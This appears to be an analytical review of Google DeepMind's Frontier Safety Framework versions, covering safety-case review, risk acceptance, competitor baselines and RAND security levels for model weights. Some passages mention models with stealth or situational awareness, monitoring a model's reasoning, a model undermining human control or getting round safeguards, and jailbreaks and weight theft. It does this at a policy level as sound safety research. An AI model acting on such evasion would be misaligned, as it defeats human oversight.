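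That passage described a future approach and did not bind Google. The current rule for the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL is more definite. Google will periodically assess the residual risk and, if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. But this level does not require a safety case. Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies. A developer that relies on this judgement no longer has to show that its safeguards would hold against a model that did have them.

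### Releases to a few trusted testers

Version 3.1 lets low-risk releases skip the full capability assessment, and defines these as small, private releases to particular groups or organisations. Reviewers must still find the residual risk acceptable "even if the model has reached a T/CCL".

It makes practical sense to let outside testers start before every test result is in, because they often help a developer find out what a model can do. A release to twenty vetted researchers also gives an attacker far fewer opportunities than a public release.

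The footnote calls for a safety case where the model has reached a CCL, but if Google has skipped the assessment, it may not know whether the model has. The safer reading is that reviewers should ask for a safety case whenever there is a real possibility that the model has reached a CCL. A more literal reading requires one only if somebody has already established that the model has reached a CCL, which is less likely if the assessment was skipped.

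Google does release models in stages. On 30 September 2026 it gave only a restricted group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Such a release might qualify for the low-risk exception, depending on the size of the group, but there is no indication that Google used it. Google published test results for the model in October.

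### Who decides

Google has never named the people who approve its safety cases. Version 2.0 came closest, with three examples of bodies that could approve response plans (the plans that follow an alert): the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how Google was carrying out the Framework. Safety cases went to "the appropriate corporate governance body", which may or may not have been one of these councils.

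In version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed the names of the councils and the whole section on governance. It gave the decision on a safety case to "the appropriate governance function". A "function" could be a department or even one senior manager, whereas a "body" suggests a committee that meets and votes. The change may be only stylistic, but it leaves readers with less information than before.

Version 3.1 restored a governance section, which is one paragraph long. In it, Google describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive", says it has clearly allocated responsibilities, and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI researcher's review, calls the section thin. The reviewer points out that it names nobody with the power to stop a release and doesn't explain how Google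 divides up decisions, escalates concerns or settles disputes between teams.

The review, written in a personal capacity, is favourable overall. It praises the TCLs for bringing safeguards in before a risk becomes severe, and the higher standard of security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It also finds the new five-step account of risk management easier to follow, and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep everything in one framework, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document for their legal obligations. The other main complaint is that Google says it may involve external experts "as needed" but does not specify when, in what role, or what they would see.

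Not naming the reviewers matters more for a safety case than it would for a fixed target, because whether an argument is adequate depends on who judges it, whereas anyone can check whether 3,000 attacks produced a success. Buhl and colleagues note that weak cases may sometimes pass because the review is subjective, and they advise developers to have different parts of the organisation write, review and stress-test a case. Google may well do this, but the Framework doesn't require it, and the "appropriate" function could include the managers responsible for launching the model on time.

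Google could describe the reviewers' role without naming their committee. It could promise that the reviewers do not report to the team that built the model, that they can refuse a release, and that only the chief executive can overrule them. These promises would still hold if the committee's name changed. Leaving out the name itself is reasonable, because companies reorganise often and a public document that names a committee soon goes out of date.

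At least once a year, Google assesses whether the Framework is still suitable and whether the company has followed it, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result. Google does not commit to publishing the assessment.

### When the safeguards fall short

If the reviewers refuse, the release cannot go ahead. What happens to the model afterwards depends on the version.

Version 1.0 let Google DeepMind choose between a pause and extra protocols. This gave it considerable discretion, since a new test is much less burdensome than a pause. Either response had to ensure that no model would reach a CCL without appropriate security, and that Google would not deploy a model at a CCL without appropriate deployment mitigations.

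Version 2.0 removed the two results and made the pause optional, but specified that a pause would last until Google could apply adequate safeguards. The framework has had no clause about a pause since version 3.0.

Little has been lost for releases, because the requirement for approval works as a pause on deployment, and since version 3.0 it has applied to every external release instead of only general ones. The main loss is in development, because versions 3.0 and 3.1 both specify that the conditions on deployment mitigations do not apply to further development. Google can therefore continue to train a model whose safety case the reviewers have rejected. If a model fails the conditions on the security of its weights, which do apply to development, Google would not consider the risk of further development acceptable, but the Framework does not state that training would then stop.

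Continued training adds little risk of misuse, because nobody outside Google can reach the model. The danger is greater for AI research and misalignment, because a model could become more capable while its developers still lack adequate safeguards. Requiring approval for high-risk internal use addresses part of this problem. A refusal would prevent Google from using the model to automate its research, which is probably the fastest route to a more dangerous successor, but human researchers could still improve the model by ordinary means.

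The Framework also sets no rules for resubmitting a safety case that has failed. Staff could strengthen the safeguards, offer the model to fewer people or rewrite the argument, then submit the case again, and they could repeat this any number of times. All three responses may be legitimate, but a reader of the final approval would not learn how many earlier cases had failed or what had changed since.

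A failure after release is harder to deal with. Reviewers must approve the safety case before deployment starts, but no version of the Framework commits Google to withdrawing a model already in use, even if someone publishes a universal jailbreak and the reviewers find the revised case inadequate. Google could restrict access or shut the model down, and in an emergency it very likely would. In version 3.0, Google said it believed its process would "reliably prevent" models with unacceptable risks from being deployed. Version 3.1 keeps the sentence but omits the word "reliably".

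### What Google tells governments

In version 1.0, Google wrote only that it was "exploring" internal policies on alerting relevant bodies, for example when a model crossed an evaluation threshold. Under such policies, Google might in some cases also tell them what safeguards it planned and how those safeguards had worked.

Version 2.0 made this a stated aim, with a much higher threshold. Google aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities if it finds that a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The information may include the model's characteristics, test results and plans for reducing the risk. Google will share it only where doing so would help make AI safer, and subject to confidentiality and the protection of proprietary information. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 keep the clause almost unchanged.

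Few ordinary situations would meet that trigger. If the reviewers have approved a release, Google has concluded that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, so the risk is no longer unmitigated. If they have refused and the model stays inside the company, Google may reasonably judge that it poses no material risk to the public. The clause seems to fit emergencies best, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights or the failure of its safeguards after release. The earlier idea of an alert when a model crossed an evaluation threshold would have better served a government that wanted time to prepare for a new capability.

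The safety case is not on the list of things Google may share, although a description of its plans for safeguards could include some of the same information. The Framework also does not commit Google to publishing its safety cases. Laws in California and the European Union may separately require Google to disclose more.

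## What counts as an acceptable level of risk

Google's reviewers approve a release if they judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Framework describes acceptable risk with a few adjectives and lists some factors for staff to consider. Both the adjectives and the factors have changed since version 2.0. The Framework gives no figure for acceptable risk, such as a number of deaths or a yearly chance of an attack.

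### The wording in three versions

| Version | What a safety case shows about severe risks | When deployment mitigations are adequate | Example of effective safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | They are "minimised to an appropriate level" | When a governance body finds the safety case adequate | None |
| 3.0 | They are "reduced to an appropriate level" | When the increase in the likelihood of severe harm is down to "an acceptable level" | The risk is "substantially lower" than from a model at the CCL without safeguards |
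| 3.1 | They are "reduced to an acceptable level" | When the increase in the likelihood of harm from the proposed release is down to "an acceptable level" | Attackers are "unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards" |

The change from "minimise" to "reduce" probably matters little. Minimising a risk usually means making it as small as possible, rather than just smaller, but Google DeepMind had already qualified the word in version 2.0, where a risk "minimised to an appropriate level" could still be well above the smallest possible level. The change from "appropriate" to "acceptable" probably matters little too, because version 3.0 already used "acceptable" for the reviewers' decision.

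The conditions for accepting a risk changed more. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it would deem the risk from a model at a misuse CCL acceptable "if, for example," it met two conditions, one on deployment mitigations and one on the security of the weights. The words "for example" meant that Google could also accept a risk on grounds it had not listed. The condition on deployment mitigations was circular, because Google had to judge that the safeguards had brought the risk to an appropriate level, and one consideration in that judgement was whether they had reduced it to an acceptable level.

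Version 3.1 uses a plain "if" and replaces the circular consideration with "the effectiveness of mitigations", which staff can at least test. This is an improvement, but the problem remains because Google DeepMind still deems a risk acceptable if it assesses that the safeguards have brought the risk "to an acceptable level". Version 3.1 also renames the "risk acceptance criteria" a "risk acceptance determination". The new name is more accurate because only Google can make the determination, whereas outsiders could apply criteria themselves.

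In the glossary of version 3.1, acceptable levels of residual risk are "as determined by the T/CCLs as relevant", which may point to a firmer standard. Google already accepts the risk of a model below every TCL and CCL, so safeguards might be sufficient when they make a model at a CCL no more dangerous in use than a model just below the relevant level. Staff could test this by giving one group of novices the protected model and another group an older model below the level, then comparing how far each group gets. But Google does not state this interpretation, and the levels contain no figures, so the standard would be only as precise as the phrase "expected harm at severe scale".

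### From a lower risk to safeguards that hold

An invented example shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose 200 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Without AI, 1% succeed, causing 2 incidents a year. With help from a model without safeguards, 10% succeed, causing 20 incidents, so the model adds 18 a year.

Google then adds safeguards that stop 90% of the groups from getting any help. The 180 blocked groups still succeed 1% of the time, causing 1.8 incidents a year. The 20 groups that get past the safeguards succeed 10% of the time, causing another 2. The total is 3.8 incidents a year, 1.8 more than the 2 expected without the model.

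These safeguards pass the test in version 3.0 because they remove nine-tenths of the added risk, and most people would call what remains "substantially lower". They would fail if the ceiling were one extra incident a year, which is the kind of preset limit Google DeepMind had in mind for Level 2 in version 1.0.

Whether the safeguards pass the test in version 3.1, that "threat actors are unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards", depends on how one reads it. If it applies to each group separately, they pass, because any single group has only a 10% chance of getting past them. If it applies to all 200 groups together, they fail, because the chance that every group is stopped is less than one in a billion, assuming that the groups succeed or fail independently. For it to be more likely than not that nobody gets through in a year, the safeguards would have to stop about 99.65% of groups,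 and the model would then add only about 0.06 incidents.

The newer test, which checks whether attackers can get past the safeguards, still has the advantage that it does not become easier to pass as a model becomes more dangerous. If staff instead compare a model with the same model stripped of its safeguards, a more dangerous model can leave more risk behind and still pass. For example, a model that would add 180 incidents without safeguards could add 18 with them, which is still a reduction of nine-tenths. The newer test doesn't become harder to pass for more dangerous models either, so reviewers have to consider the scale of possible harm separately.

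Google DeepMind already used a stricter test of this kind for machine learning research in version 3.0. Its example was that outside attackers or the model itself are "very unlikely" to get around the safeguards. Version 3.1 keeps "very unlikely" for research but uses "unlikely" for misuse, without explaining the difference. Both are only examples of what test results might suggest, and a model does not have to meet either.

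The reviewers also ask how much a model increases the *likelihood* of harm, a measure that can understate the benefit of safeguards when incidents are common. In the example, the chance of at least one incident in a year is about 87% without AI, 98% with the protected model and almost 100% with the unprotected one. The protected model raises the likelihood by 11 percentage points and the unprotected one by 13, so on this measure the safeguards achieve very little, although they prevent 16 incidents a year. The problem disappears for rare catastrophes, where the likelihood of an event and the expected number of events are nearly the same. But version 3.1 also covers significant harm, which may be less rare, and for such harm the reviewers would do better to count incidents.

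### What raises or lowers the bar

Version 2.0 of the framework listed only two factors, the likelihood and consequences of misuse. Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind has listed five for misuse: the effectiveness of the safeguards; the likelihood and consequences of misuse or safeguard failure; the scope of the release; the capabilities and safeguards of other public models; and past incidents. It has never given the factors weights, and staff "could" consider them but do not have to.

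Effectiveness describes how good the safeguards are, while the other four mostly affect how good they need to be. If staff find that the safeguards in the example stop 95% of groups instead of 90%, their estimate of the incidents the model adds falls from 1.8 a year to 0.9. An unskilled red team can lower the estimate in the same way by finding fewer ways through, even though the safeguards are no better.

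The likelihood and consequences of misuse can raise or lower the standard that safeguards must meet. If 400 groups try instead of 200, the protected model adds 3.6 incidents. The same factor covers improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, for instance through better software built around it. If such software lets the groups that get past the safeguards succeed 20% of the time instead of 10%, the model adds 3.8 incidents even with 200 groups. The factor also covers the chance that someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts the safeguards. A jailbreak that cuts the share of groups they stop from 90% to 50% would raise the number of added incidents to 9. Reviewers who took these possibilities seriously would demand a margin, so safeguards that are only just good enough on the day of release would not pass. The standard is lower if the assessment is that few people will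 try or that a successful attack would do limited damage.

A narrow release lowers the risk further. Suppose Google gives the model only to some vetted companies, and 2 of the 200 groups get access through them. Even without safeguards, the model would add only 0.18 incidents a year. Limited scope is therefore a strong argument for releasing a model in stages, but it is easy to misuse, because an approval for 20 companies is little evidence of what the risk would be with 2,000. Since reviewers judge the proposed release, they should reassess the risk each time Google widens access.

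Past incidents are the only factor that Google explicitly says can either raise or lower the strength of the safeguards required. Safeguards have to be stronger if data suggest a high likelihood of attempted misuse, but "would not have to be so strong" if data suggest a low one. Relaxing safeguards on this basis is risky when the potential harm is severe. Under the rule of three, a year without an attack is still compatible with a true rate of up to three attacks a year. A clean record also comes mostly from earlier models that could not have helped attackers much, so it is weak evidence of what people will do with a model that can. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the counterpart of Google's Framework, acknowledges in a footnote that new kinds of severe risk may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. Google's list of factors does not include a similar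 warning.

Past incidents and the likelihood of misuse also overlap. A reviewer counts the same evidence twice by lowering the estimate of how many people will attempt misuse because few have tried, and then relaxing the standard because there have been no past incidents.

### A rival's model as a reason to release

The remaining factor is what other companies have already released. Google reasons that releasing its own model is less likely to increase risk materially if another developer's public model is at the same TCL or CCL and has less effective safeguards.

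Suppose a rival has released an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50% of groups. If all 200 groups use it, the 100 that get past the safeguards succeed 10% of the time and the 100 that are stopped succeed 1% of the time, which makes 11 incidents a year. Google now releases its own model, with safeguards that stop 90%. Attackers have no reason to switch to the better-protected model, so the number of incidents stays at 11. Because the release adds no incidents, the same safeguards that failed to meet a ceiling of one extra incident now meet it.

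This is a sound account of what one release changes. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, holding the model back would protect no one, and doctors, programmers and everyone else with a good use for it would have to do without.

However, the calculation assumes that attackers choose one model and stay with it. A group that fails with the rival's model can try Google's next. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, 55% of groups get help from at least one model, up from 50% before the release. The release then adds 0.9 incidents a year, which is just below the ceiling. If the same tricks work on both models, the release again adds close to zero incidents. Google would need to know how similar the safeguards are, which is hard to learn about a competitor's product.

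The reasoning becomes more troubling when every company uses it. Suppose ten companies each release an equally capable model with safeguards that stop 90% of groups, and attackers try all ten models. The first model adds 1.8 incidents a year. Each later model adds fewer, because some groups have already got what they needed from an earlier one. From the seventh onwards, each adds less than one, and the tenth adds 0.7. Together the ten models add almost 12. Each of the last four companies could correctly conclude that its release makes a small difference, and no company would be responsible for the total.

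The effect would be larger if one developer carelessly published the weights of a model at the CCL. Attackers would then have all the help they wanted, so later models with the same capability would add almost no risk, however poorly their developers protected them.

Google also uses two baselines. When it decides whether a model has reached a misuse CCL, it compares the harm with a world without generative AI. When it decides whether the release is acceptable, it may compare the harm with a world that already contains other companies' models. In the example, a model can therefore need a safety case because it adds 18 incidents relative to the first baseline, and still be acceptable to release because it adds none relative to the second. A competitor's release can therefore lower the standard for Google's safeguards even though Google's model is still at the CCL.

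As written, the factor works only in this direction. Google doesn't say it will strengthen its safeguards if competitors protect their models better, or commit to a new assessment if the weaker model disappears. Suppose the rival improves its safeguards until they stop 99% of groups. Google's model is then easier to misuse, and if all the groups move to it, they cause 3.8 incidents a year, compared with about 2.2 if they had only the rival's model. Google may update its residual risk assessment after such a change, but the reasons it lists for doing so concern monitoring after release and reported incidents, which might not reveal a competitor's improvement.

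Google leaves this comparison out of its list for machine learning research and misalignment. That is reasonable, because a similar model elsewhere doesn't reduce the damage if a model helps Google automate its research or undermines human control inside the company. For both kinds of risk, the Framework does allow comparisons with other developers on protecting the weights.

### Proportionality and innovation

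In a note at the end of its conditions for accepting risk, Google DeepMind calls proportionality "central" to deciding whether a safeguard has reduced a risk far enough, though it is not one of the five factors. It says safeguards and their effects should be proportionate to the expected impact of the model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

On one reading, proportionality means that a model that could help kill thousands of people needs stronger safeguards than one that could help with a costly fraud. The lighter procedure for TCLs follows this principle. But the mention of innovation also allows reviewers to count a safeguard's drawbacks against it. Suppose Google could stop 99% of groups instead of 90%, which would cut the extra incidents from 1.8 to 0.18, but only by refusing one in ten legitimate questions about biology. Reviewers could reject the stricter setting as disproportionate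 and accept the 1.8 extra incidents.

This may be the right decision. Biologists might use the model to develop vaccines, and a safeguard that made it useless to them could lead to more deaths than it prevented. But the Framework gives no method for making this comparison. It does not define innovation, which could mean the benefits to users and science or Google's own ability to compete, and these can conflict. A company can also see the lost customers and delayed launches caused by a safeguard much more clearly than attacks that may never happen.

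Version 3.0 called three times for bringing the risk of severe harm to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk". Taken literally, this would allow more risk to remain after safeguards if the model posed more risk to begin with. Google DeepMind presumably meant that the safeguards should be proportionate, as the note says. Version 3.1 removed the phrase from the conditions, but similar wording remains in the introduction to the rules on misuse.

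### How OpenAI words its standard

OpenAI's central phrase is no more precise than Google's. A model that reaches a "High" capability level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do. But OpenAI does define severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its process also calls for an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, without giving figures. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the document for generally not saying how much assurance the safeguards must provide. OpenAI is stricter than Google about relaxing safeguards in response to competitors. It must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It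 may then relax its own only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it acknowledges the change publicly, and if it remains more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim. If it met these conditions, OpenAI could still go from stopping 90% of groups to stopping 60% in the example. These rules date from April 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version.

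### Judgement or a number

Google says it relies on judgement because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. Other developers take a similar view. METR found in December 2025 that most safety policies, unlike those of xAI and Magic, do not rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. It quotes Microsoft as saying that qualitative capability thresholds offer "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

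Safeguards would be very hard to test against the risk limits that other industries use. Buhl and colleagues cited one such limit, a yearly chance below one in ten million of an accident that kills a thousand or more people. Suppose that one in a thousand of the extra incidents in the example would kill that many. The protected model would then have about a 1 in 560 chance each year of causing such an attack. To meet the limit, the safeguards could let through only one group in 180,000. By the rule of three, a red team would need about 540,000 independent attacks, all unsuccessful, to demonstrate that rate. No company could run such a test with skilled attackers, so it would have to withhold the model or rely on estimates that no experiment could confirm.

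A looser limit would be easier to test, but somebody would have to choose it. Without the consensus that METR found missing, a company has no obvious right to decide how many extra deaths the public should tolerate. People might also trust a published number more than they should. If staff know that the limit is one extra incident a year, they may keep adjusting uncertain inputs until their estimate falls just below the limit.

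Clymer and colleagues nevertheless use a fixed threshold, although whether a model meets it still depends on experts' estimates. In the 200-group example, the safeguards meet a ceiling of one extra incident only if there are at most 111 attempts a year. If experts' estimates range from 50 to 500 attempts, the model could add from 0.45 to 4.5 incidents.

With a fixed ceiling, reviewers who disagree have to argue about facts, such as whether 50 or 500 groups will try, and monitoring after release can show whose estimate was closer. A developer that chose its inputs cautiously, as Clymer and colleagues advise, would assume 500, and its safeguards would then have to stop about 98% of groups instead of 90%. If reviewers only have to decide whether a risk is "acceptable", two of them can agree on every estimate and still reach opposite decisions, and later events can't show which of them applied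 the standard correctly.

A threshold would also make Google's decisions easier to compare over time. Without one, reviewers who accepted 1.8 extra incidents for one model may find 2.5 reasonable for the next, especially if competitors have released something similar. The standard could then drift a long way even if each decision is careful. To prevent this, the threshold would need to specify, along with the number, what counts as an incident, whether the baseline includes other companies' models, and whether the limit applies to each release or to all of Google's models together. The last point matters because a company that releases ten models can produce the same total as the ten developers in the example.

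Reviewers who approve a release without a numerical risk threshold still accept some level of risk on the public's behalf, but people outside the review don't know what that level is. The objection that nobody has the right to choose a number therefore applies equally to these reviewers. Governments and the public could at least dispute a published threshold. It could be set without prior agreement, and a poor first figure would be easier to correct than an unstated one.

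The argument from immature science is stronger, but Google's definitions of its CCLs weaken it. Judging whether a model has reached the CBRN or cyber CCL already requires an estimate of the expected harm it would add. Google DeepMind also writes that test results and "expert-driven estimates of other parameters" will enable it to assess the residual risk. If these estimates are good enough to show that a model is dangerous without safeguards, they should be good enough to set at least a provisional limit on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Google could let reviewers depart from this limit when the evidence is poor, if they record their reasons before the release.

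## The security levels recommended for dangerous capabilities

Google's safeguards against misuse work only when people use the model through Google. Monitoring, account bans and identity checks happen on Google's servers, so someone who steals the weights avoids them and can also train the refusals away. In the example with 200 groups, a thief who posted the weights online would raise the number of incidents from 3.8 a year back to 20.

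A stolen model is also cheap to use. In its report on securing model weights, the research institute RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Apart from computing power, a thief needs only the model's architecture, and may be able to work that out from the weights. Theft is also permanent because, although Google can patch a jailbreak, it cannot patch or recall a copy on someone else's computer.

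### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and divided attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect the techniques behind AI models, uses the same classes.

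| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical operation | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months, or an employee with access | Up to $1 million (far less for an insider) |
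| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists for a year, with the resources of a state | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists for years, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion |

RAND counted 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. It judged that eight were probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, so a developer aiming for SL3 or below may leave those eight unguarded. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

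None of the levels guarantees that a model's weights won't be stolen. A system at SL4 can "likely thwart most standard operations" by leading state attackers, but the top states can each run more than a hundred such operations a year. In a hypothetical case where a system stops 95% of them, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts still has a 64% chance of getting the weights at least once.

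### What each version recommends

Version 1.0 had five security levels, which Google DeepMind compared roughly with the scale in RAND's 2023 interim report. Level 0 meant ordinary industry controls, such as multi-factor authentication. Level 1 restricted access to the most valuable weights (about RAND level 3), and Level 2 stopped people outside the core research team from accessing raw weights on their own (RAND levels 3 to 4). At Level 3, developers could access the models only from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations (RAND level 4). At Level 4, people generally could not access the weights (RAND level 5).

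Google DeepMind did not assign any of these levels to a CCL. Since version 2.0, it has used RAND's scale directly and recommended a level for each CCL.

| CCL | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN (only biological in 1.0) | None assigned | SL2 | SL2 | Level 2+ |
| Cyber | None assigned | SL2 | SL2 | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Not covered | SL2 | Level 2+ |
| Accelerating AI research | None assigned | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
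| Automating AI research | None assigned | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |

Security Level 2 in version 1.0 was stricter than the SL2 in later versions. Version 1.0 used Google DeepMind's own scale and listed Security Level 2 among the protections against internal access at Deployment Level 2, the level with the robustness target. Version 2.0 extended a process derived from Deployment Level 2 to every misuse CCL, but for CBRN and cyber it recommended only RAND's SL2. If RAND's interim scale matched the final one, this was at least one RAND level lower than version 1.0's Security Level 2.

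Google recommends security levels only for models that have reached a CCL, and it never recommends SL5. For models that have reached only a TCL, Google just has to judge that their security is adequate. The recommendations are minimums for the whole field, and Google allows itself several grounds for departing from them. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any CCL.

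### Why misuse gets the lower levels

For CBRN, Google DeepMind accepts that a leak could be highly damaging, because some of these weapons are hard to defend against. But it reasons that the model would most help low- to medium-resourced actors, who are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as an OC3 group.

This assumes that the thief and the user are the same person. A criminal gang might steal the weights to blackmail Google, then publish them when Google refuses to pay. An employee might leak them because they believe all models should be open. In either case, a small extremist group that could not have broken into Google could then download the model. The security level should therefore depend on who might steal the weights and let them spread, whatever their motive. OC3 includes several such people, as well as well-resourced terrorist groups that might want the model for themselves.

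The argument is stronger against going beyond SL3. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, and a state with its own weapons programme probably gains less from the model than an amateur would.

The assumption that weak attackers are bad at stealing may also be becoming outdated. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI as of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise, than the language models of 2025 had. In an earlier RAND study, AI had given participants no statistically significant help. Breaking into Google is much harder than most hacking exercises, and AI helps defenders too. But RAND defined its attacker classes partly by skill and money, and if AI supplies the skill, an operation with a budget of $10,000 may be able to do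 what once required a much larger budget.

Google DeepMind gives a quite different reason for the cyber level. Since version 3.0, it has conceded that a model that greatly assists cyber attacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", and neither SL2 nor Level 2+ is meant to stop such actors. But it argues that the damage from a theft would be limited because automated cyber defence and society would adapt, so higher security would not justify the harm to innovation.

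This argument has some merit, because Google would still have the model after the theft and could use it to find and fix the weaknesses that the thief was looking for. But the Framework describes this adaptation as a response to the theft, and people can respond only to a theft they know about. RAND found that most advanced persistent threats, a category of intruders that includes state hackers, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even when a fix exists, many organisations are slow to install it, which is why attacks on out-of-date software still work.

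The argument also fits poorly with the definition of the cyber CCL. A model reaches that level only if it adds expected harm at a severe scale, and an estimate of expected harm should already account for better defences. If adaptation made the theft tolerable, it is hard to see why the model would be at the CCL. Google could reply that defences would improve further after a known theft, but it would need to show that they would improve quickly enough.

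A stronger argument for moderate security is that the most capable states would gain little from the model because they already have excellent hackers. Google does not make this argument, which would not apply to states that have money but less skilled hackers.

For harmful manipulation, Google DeepMind argues that the harm would develop more slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Slower harm does give people more time to notice and react. Google DeepMind offers no evidence about how well society's defences would work, but it describes the CCL as exploratory.

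Google cites harm to innovation as a reason against stronger security for both cyber and manipulation, but does not estimate how large that harm would be. Unlike an overcautious refusal filter, stricter security mainly slows down Google's own researchers, because customers use the model through Google's servers whether or not its weights are well protected. That can still delay useful products, and the highest security levels could make the model harder to offer online.

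### Why AI research gets the higher levels

Google DeepMind recommends more security for models that can do AI research because a thief could use one to build more powerful models and reach the other dangerous capabilities. A model that fully automates the research could do this quickly, which could be "catastrophic" if nobody had an effective defence. Google DeepMind therefore recommends SL4 for that model, even though this would substantially hinder innovation, and stresses that the whole field must adopt the same level.

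Both levels look too low by the reasoning that Google applies to CBRN. The actors who would gain most from an automated AI researcher are those with enough computing power to use it, mainly states and large companies. Google DeepMind noted in the Gemini 3 Pro report that most of its threat models for AI research involve well-resourced actors. SL3 is designed to stop criminals and insiders, and SL4 to stop most routine operations by states. A model that could automate AI research would probably be a top priority for every major intelligence agency, which would make it a target for OC5 operations.

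Google argues for stopping at SL3 in the case of acceleration because it expects the faster progress to come from models built into a company's workflows, which would make the weights alone worth less to a thief. This is plausible for a small criminal group, but a rival laboratory or a state with its own AI programme already has researchers and tools to combine with the model, and may be able to steal Google's methods as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the techniques behind AI models are harder to protect than the weights, because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

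The best defence of recommending SL4 for automation is that SL5 was impractical. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it. Recommending SL5 might have done little good, but it would at least have shown how far the available protection fell short of the danger. A reader of the Framework could easily take SL4 to be enough.

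### Security Level 2+

Version 3.1 introduced Security Level 2+, which uses RAND's SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Google DeepMind gives these examples of what the extra measures "may include":

- dedicated teams for insider risk
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
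- sandboxes, or isolated environments, for processing untrusted inputs
- advanced red-teaming that imitates well-resourced attackers
- active searches for intruders, with staff able to respond at any hour

Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers are almost exactly the people in OC3, so Level 2+ addresses the same threats as SL3. But RAND defines SL3 as a level at which a system can probably stop these attackers, while Google says only that the measures at Level 2+ are "designed to address risks" from them.

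According to Google's footnote on SL3, that level may include everything in Level 2+ together with measures to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. At Level 2+, Google relies mainly on noticing suspicious behaviour to stop an engineer who has passed every background check, has permission to work with the weights, and decides to sell them. At SL3, the engineer would also need a colleague's approval to reach the weights. Google may well require that approval already, but Level 2+ does not call for it.

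The change still fixed a serious omission, because from February 2025 to April 2026 the recommended level for a model that could help build a biological weapon did not cover insiders. But Google did not revise its reasoning to match. In the CBRN entry, it still argues that the relevant actors are weaker than OC3 groups, which supports the old level better than the new one. The only reason given in the change log is protection against non-state actors and insiders, and Flynn and colleagues did not mention the increase when they updated their post to announce version 3.1.

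Version 3.1 also widened the security measures to cover unauthorised changes to the weights as well as theft. An attacker who secretly altered a model could weaken its safeguards for every user without taking a copy. RAND's report covers only stealing or copying weights, and its list of attacks leaves out tampering with training data, so a company could reach one of RAND's security levels and still be easy to sabotage.

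### What "generally aligned" means

Version 2.0 of the framework recommends security "at a level generally aligned with" the relevant RAND level. Later versions shorten this to "Security level 2" or "Security level 3", with a footnote explaining that the meaning is the same. All three versions specify that they refer to RAND's goals and principles, not its benchmarks.

RAND gives each security level a goal and a benchmark. The goal of SL3 is a system that can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders. The benchmark is a list of measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for achieving this, such as requiring several people to authorise sensitive access. Google aims for a system that stops the attackers specified in a level's goal, but does not promise to use any particular measure from the benchmark.

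RAND partly supports this reading. Google quotes its statement that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform security teams without overruling them. Google also designs many of its own chips and data centres, so it may have better ways to achieve the same protection. A goal can even be more demanding than a list of measures, since a company could adopt every measure and still have its model weights stolen.

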